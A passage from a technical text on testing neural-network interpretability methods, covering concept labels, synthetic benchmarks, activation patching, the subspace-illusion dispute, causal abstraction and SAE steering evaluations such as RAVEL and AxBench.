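The network may also lack the concept. Bau and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add colour to black-and-white images. Almost none of its units detected colours, as expected, since its inputs had no colour. If a probe also fails to find the concept, it is more likely, though not certain, that the network lacks it.

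A label may also group examples differently from the network or the tool. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified mentions of a living room in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, and it wasn't active on the French phrase. The latent is therefore an almost perfect detector of the English phrase "living room" but a poor detector of the concept. Since ordinary probes generally handled such changes better, the network may have a broader concept that the SAE split by language.

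The labels may be wrong. Another latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with a standard dataset. Three language models labelled 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and their majority label differed from the dataset's for 25% of them. If the majority labels are right, a perfect detector would agree with the dataset on only 75% of these sentences. The latent did better on the mislabelled sentences than a probe trained on the original labels, but its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

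Wrong or careless labels can raise a score as well. One latent separated text by ChatGPT from text by people with an AUROC of 0.82, but it mostly responded to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop.

Some cases remain hard to classify. SAEs tended to use ten or more latents with no clear meaning to represent which name comes first, although there are only two possible answers. These latents were more similar across random seeds than chance would predict, which might suggest that the network makes finer distinctions. But Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations drawn from just two round clusters, so the finer divisions in those data came from the SAE. A suitable SAE with many latents had a lower training loss there than an ideal one with two.

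### Synthetic data with labelled concepts

Synthetic datasets let researchers create these problems one at a time. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces two for concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled concepts and then use only those predictions to choose an answer. The datasets were built partly because existing labels can be poor. The bird dataset that Klotz and colleagues used, for example, has noisy, missing and subjective concept labels.

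In one dataset, models classify cartoon robots into two types. Each robot has nine body parts with two main forms each, such as a square or round head, and the researchers choose the rule that links the parts to the type. They can then control each possible cause of a low score:

- They can lower the image resolution until a part is no longer visible, so that no model could detect it.
- They can replace the images with tables of the true body parts, so that any remaining errors can't come from detecting concepts.
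- They can label foot shape as one concept (flat or pointed) or as ten narrower ones, while the rule stays the same.
- They can add errors to the concept labels and measure how much these lower the score.

In the other dataset from Skirzyński and colleagues, the task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. It has 27 concepts, one for the validity of each row, column and block, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. If a model makes independent errors on 1% of the concepts, it rejects $1 - 0.99^{27}$, or about 24%, of valid boards. Because the rule is known, they can attribute these failures to small errors in the concepts rather than to a bad rule.

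Knowing the rule that defines a task doesn't show what an ordinary network uses. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) acknowledge this problem in *CENDRe*, which tests methods for extracting concepts from networks that classify signals, such as machine vibrations. They know which patterns determine the class in their synthetic signals, and they assume that a trained network relies on those patterns. One score is the share of an extracted concept's highlighted region that falls inside the true pattern. This score allows for a network that uses only part of a pattern, because a small highlight entirely inside the pattern can still score 1.

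Their method did about as well as earlier ones at finding the patterns and better at ranking their importance. It can also highlight frequencies, whereas the earlier methods highlight only moments in time. If a network recognises a fault from a constant hum, a method limited to moments in time can't show which frequency matters, however well it groups the network's activations.

Researchers can use the robot dataset to test Holzapfel and colleagues' assumption by generating robots with only one of two body parts that always occurred together in training, such as square heads and pointed feet.

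## Intervention tests

Editing a robot's feet or a bird's belly shows how a network responds to a different input, but not which internal quantity carries the difference. To find that out, researchers use an intervention, in which they change an activation partway through the computation, let the later layers run as usual, and observe the output.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Suppose a language model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France". A researcher believes that a direction $v$ of length 1 in a middle layer represents a city's country. Let $h$ be the activation vector in that layer at the last token of the city's name.

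Ablation removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$:

$$h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

An intervention test can take a direction thought to represent a country and set the activation's component along it to zero. If the model can no longer name the country, it depended on that direction. Some researchers instead replace the component with its average over many inputs, because the network may never produce a zero there.

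Steering adds a multiple of the direction $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, with a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses. With an SAE, the researcher can instead set a latent to a fixed value, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen latent changes.

Activation patching takes the new value from another input:

1. The researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the activation vector $h_{\text{Tokyo}}$.
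2. She runs it on "Paris is in the country of" as far as the same layer, which gives $h_{\text{Paris}}$.
3. She gives the Paris vector Tokyo's value along $v$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{Paris}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{Tokyo}} - v \cdot h_{\text{Paris}})\,v.$$

4. She lets the later layers finish and reads the answer.

If the value along $v$ is 3 for Paris and −2 for Tokyo, the patch subtracts $5v$. The answer should change from "France" to "Japan". The researcher then makes the same change while the model completes "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be "French". But if later layers read the language from a direction with cosine similarity 0.6 to $v$, the patch also shifts the value along that direction by $-5 \times 0.6 = -3$, and the model may answer "Japanese".

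"Interchange intervention" is another name for patching. Researchers tend to use the term when they compare the patched output with the prediction of an explicit hypothesis, as in InterpBench's training method.

### RAVEL's scores

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this experiment into a benchmark. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The facts about each city provide an external reference, and the main experiments use only questions that the model, Llama2-7B, usually answers correctly.

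For an attribute $A$, the cause score is the share of patches after which the model gives the other city's value for $A$. The isolation score covers the remaining attributes. It is the share of patches that leave the model's answer unchanged, averaged over those attributes. The combined score is

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\,].$$

If patching the country direction changes the country correctly in 80% of cases, and the other answers stay the same in 50% of cases on average, the combined score is 65%.

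A patch that does nothing would get a combined score of about 50%, so a score at that level does not show partial success. The patch's cause score would be near zero and its isolation score near the model's ordinary accuracy, which is 97% for cities, so the combined score there would be about 49%. This probably explains why one of the frozen dictionaries described earlier could fail completely and still score 0.485 on causal editing.

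The table shows how well several methods found a "country" feature, tested on cities that they had not seen in training.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 58.6% | 36.3% | 47.5% |
| SAE | 70.0% | 40.4% | 55.2% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 83.8% | 30.1% | 57.0% |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6% | 82.7% | 74.2% |

DAS uses gradient descent to find directions whose replacement produces the desired answer. The multi-task version also trains them to leave the other answers unchanged. PCA and the SAE find their directions without examples of the desired answers, and a classifier then picks the directions that predict the country.

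Averaged over all five entity types, the SAEs scored 48.6%, about what a patch that does nothing would score, while multi-task DAS scored 60.1%. These were early SAEs, and their reconstruction errors could also change answers. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues instead train a mask to select which latents to transfer from one city to the other, so the test depends less on a classifier picking the right ones.

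Country and language were among the hardest pairs of attributes to separate. All five supervised methods had trouble with them, although language and continent could be separated. The methods may have missed two separate representations, or the model may derive the language from the country. In that case, correctly replacing the country should also change the language, and RAVEL would penalise the correct result. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in the model and regard this as information about how the model organises knowledge.

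### What correlation cannot show

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network that makes the difference between correlation and use easy to see. It takes a number $x$, computes the hidden activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

A probe on $h_1$ would predict the input perfectly. But $h_1$ has an outgoing weight of zero, so changing its value leaves the output unchanged. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Because $h_1$ and $h_3$ are equal on every input, labelled data cannot distinguish them, but a single patch can.

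Huang and colleagues found something similar in RAVEL. A linear probe could read a Nobel laureate's year of birth from the activations with 100% accuracy in new prompts. They also used a method based on such probes to find the relevant directions, but replacing the values along those directions with another laureate's produced the other laureate's birth year in only 0.8% of cases. The probe's accuracy was about 1% on laureates missing from its training data, so it had probably learned to recognise individuals.

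### Whether interventions escape circularity

A cluster or an SAE latent comes from the network under study, but the procedure that produced it usually does not account for what later layers do with it. Measuring its effect on the output therefore provides new information, and a prediction about that effect can fail. This is an advantage over explained variance or auto-interpretability scores.

Intervention tests lose some of their advantage when researchers use the model's output to find the direction. DAS trains a direction to have the effect that the cause score measures, much as TREPAN chooses splits to match the labels used to measure fidelity. Success on the training pairs is therefore weak evidence. Reporting only the latents with the largest effects also tends to overstate those effects, a bias known as the winner's curse.

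A random direction might also change the output. In a space of $d$ dimensions, replacing a random $k$-dimensional subspace transfers on average a fraction $k/d$ of the squared difference between two activations. Llama2-7B has 4,096 dimensions in each layer, so one random direction transfers about 0.02%, which should have little effect. But for most attributes, DAS did best with larger subspaces, such as 512 or 2,048 dimensions. A random subspace of 2,048 dimensions would transfer half the squared difference on average, which might well be enough to change some answers. Huang and colleagues compare their methods with replacing the whole activation, but a random subspace of the same size would be a closer control. For steering, the control should be a random vector of the same length, since adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can disrupt a model's text.

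Researchers may also choose the outcome after seeing the results, which is double dipping, like selecting voxels and testing them on the same data. Suppose someone ablates a latent, reads the new outputs, and decides that they have become less formal. If she could have noticed any of 20 independent properties, and each had a 5% chance of appearing to change, the chance that at least one would appear to change is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

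### The subspace illusion

A patch can have exactly the predicted effect even if the network doesn't normally use the patched direction. In the tiny network, an input of 1 gives the hidden activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Take the direction that combines the first two activations equally, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and patch from the second input into the first. The result is

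$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{5 - 1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1),$$

and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although $h_3$, the only activation that normally carries the input, is still 1.

The patch works by combining two directions that have no effect when patched separately. The activation $h_1$ differs between the inputs but can't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction disconnected. The activation $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, so they call its direction dormant. Patching along the sum of the two directions uses the difference in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, which creates a pathway that no ordinary input would activate.

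They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS to find one direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode which name comes first, although an earlier analysis had found that this layer contributes little to the task. MLP layers are a likely place for the illusion because they have more activations than outputs. This one has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. For comparison, they also trained a direction in the residual stream, which all the information at that position has to pass through.

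The first results column shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's log-odds preference for the right name over the wrong one. Above 100%, the average preference switches to the wrong name.

| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: the trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
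| MLP: the whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: the trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: the whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

If the MLP carried the information, replacing all of it should have had some effect in the same direction. The residual-stream direction passes this check. It also passes when its disconnected part is removed, though that part is only approximated here as what three important attention heads do not use.

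Makelov and colleagues tested on held-out sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, but this didn't expose the illusion. They could even find an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The illusion may also explain an earlier finding that a small change to an MLP layer's weights can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the layer doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such edits are approximately equivalent to changing activations along one direction, and that the approximation stops working when they remove the disconnected part.

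### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". Activations usually vary across inputs in some directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

They show this with the same tiny network. Patching along $(0, 0, 1)$, the faithful direction, changes only $h_3$ and raises the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with that vector gives only 1.8. The test would therefore reject the faithful direction.

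The result is 1.8 only if the vector keeps its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5 again. The illusory direction reduces to a multiple of the same vector, so it also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without. In this network, the test therefore either accepts both directions or rejects both. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their example, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. In a language model, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, which is harder to justify.

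Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. The average log-odds in favour of the right name was about 3.5, or 33 to 1. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1, so most answers stay the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, and three contributions of this size would reverse the preference. Counting flipped answers misses partial contributions, but the percentage reduction in log-odds can look large when nothing important has changed. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the log-odds fall by about 50%.

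Makelov and colleagues ran a second experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, training each direction on a single pair of facts. The reply by Wu and colleagues has a stronger objection to this experiment than to the first. A direction trained this way only needs to make the model return one particular answer, and it would probably not work for any other fact. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

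A successful patch along the MLP direction doesn't show that GPT-2 Small normally gets the position of the names from that layer, whatever one calls the effect. The clearest evidence for this is the comparison with the whole activation, which doesn't depend on how one splits the direction.

### Mappings that are too flexible

Patching along a direction assumes the network represents the concept linearly. Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, doesn't require this. A researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "decide which name comes first, then output the other one". She looks for a reversible map that converts the network's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. To test the match, she converts the activations of two inputs, swaps the relevant coordinates, converts back, and checks whether the network gives the answer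 the algorithm would give after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the answers agree.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under their assumptions, whenever an algorithm and a network both solve the task, some map between them achieves perfect accuracy. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has activations that would produce each possible output. Roughly, a complicated enough map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. It can use the activations to identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose activations that produce this answer.

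The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the evidence about random networks comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as maps and applied them to Pythia models on the name-completion task. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, and near-perfect accuracy on a 410-million-parameter model long before it had learned the task. In a small network with random weights that compared pairs of inputs, the most complicated map exceeded 80% accuracy, where guessing would be right about half the time.

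The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy during training followed the model's own performance fairly closely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although some features need more than one linear dimension. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have non-linear representations, which linear maps would miss.

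Linearity doesn't completely remove the problem. The subspace illusion arises even with a single linear direction. The linear maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear account of their results but say they can't justify it formally.

Held-out inputs provide a separate defence, but the choice of inputs matters. The learned non-linear maps did very well on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the names were absent from training. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it does not guarantee that a researcher can learn one from a limited sample that also works on new cases.

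### When an ablation changes nothing

Ablation can hide a contribution that a component normally makes, whereas illusory patches create an effect that the network doesn't normally have. Suppose a zebra classifier has two detectors, one for stripes on the body and one for stripes on the legs, and outputs "zebra" if either is active. On a photo that shows both, removing either detector alone doesn't change the output. Someone who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use stripes, because the output changes only when both are removed.

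Méloux and colleagues recount that McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a "hydra effect" in language models: after a component is ablated, later components can compensate for it, including some that are normally inactive on the task. A component that matters in the intact model may therefore appear unimportant when ablated.

Testing combinations would help, but there are many of them. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and almost half a million groups of three. Researchers usually need other evidence to decide which groups to test.

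Patching single components can also miss an effect because the information may be spread out. Wu and colleagues trained directions for name position in the attention heads of one layer of GPT-2 Small. Patching any single head flipped no answers. Patching together the two heads that earlier work had identified as important flipped fewer than 20%, while patching the layer's full attention output flipped about 48%.

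Ablation is still better than steering for testing whether the researcher has found all the latents that carry a concept. Steering a few latents may change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others, whereas zeroing removes the concept only if none are missed. Karvonen and colleagues chose zero ablation for SCR and TPP for this reason. If ablation succeeds and unrelated abilities survive, that is good evidence that the chosen latents include most of what matters, but a failed ablation is hard to interpret.

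### Steering and AxBench

If SAE latents represent the concepts in their descriptions, increasing a latent should put its concept into the model's text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they steered the model while it answered ten ordinary instructions. A language model then rated from 0 to 2 how well the answer included the concept, followed the instruction, and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

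$$\frac{3}{\tfrac{1}{c} + \tfrac{1}{i} + \tfrac{1}{f}},$$

which punishes any weak rating. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. A model that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly therefore scores nothing. They used half the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the score.

Prompting the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs also did worse than a much simpler vector, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Wu and colleagues calculated this vector from only 144 examples per concept. The SAEs did poorly even though every concept should have had a suitable latent, since the concepts came from descriptions of the SAEs' own latents.

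The latents' directions may still be right. Automatic descriptions summarise when a latent is active, and the same latent may have a different effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, addressed this by using labelled data to choose and name latents. They matched each latent's activity with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They then discarded latents that scored poorly on an estimate of steering ability, kept the 50 best matches, and used 20 instructions to choose a steering strength for each. These latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but less well than prompting.

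This is a partial rebuttal. It shows that some carefully chosen latents steer well, but not that a typical latent does, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected latents partly for their expected steering ability. They also report that latents chosen only by their match with the tags were surprisingly good at producing the tagged concept. That is better evidence that what a latent detects is linked to what it causes, because steering ability played no part in the selection.

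Steering performance is an imperfect measure of whether a concept is correct. Prompting scores highest without identifying anything inside the network, and a vector trained to produce text about baseball may work through a pathway that the model seldom uses. Practitioners who want control can reasonably prefer the highest-scoring method, but to show that the network uses a concept, researchers need to compare the effect of an intervention with the effect they would expect if it did.

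### Conditions for strong evidence

Before patching the country direction, the researcher should write down the answers she expects. Replacing Paris's country with Tokyo's should produce "Japan", a prediction that is much easier to prove wrong than "the answer will change". She should also decide in advance how to measure the effect, because the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small looks important by one measure and nearly irrelevant by another.

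The predictions should include answers that stay the same, and these must be facts the model wouldn't infer from the country. If a patch changes the country the model associates with Paris, the currency should change too. For an answer that stays the same, the river that runs through Paris is a better choice than its language. A patch that changes the country and currency but not the river is hard to explain as general damage. Strict interchange intervention training applies a similar idea to whole components by requiring that swaps outside the known circuit leave the output unchanged.

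Random controls should match the patch in number of dimensions and size of change. For a direction that the researcher trained, random directions are too weak a control, because they were not fitted to the outcome. A fairer control repeats the whole training procedure on a network with random weights, or on the same network with the answers shuffled among countries. If it still scores well, the original success may come from the procedure's flexibility. A further check is to replace the component's whole activation, because the direction's effect should not vanish when the rest of the activation is also replaced.

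The test should use cities, countries and prompts that were not used to find the direction or choose the strength. New cities in countries already used would be a weak test, since a flexible map could have learned a separate rule for each country. If a direction found without any Japanese or Brazilian cities still transfers "Japan" and "Brazil" correctly, the result is unlikely to come from memorised answers.
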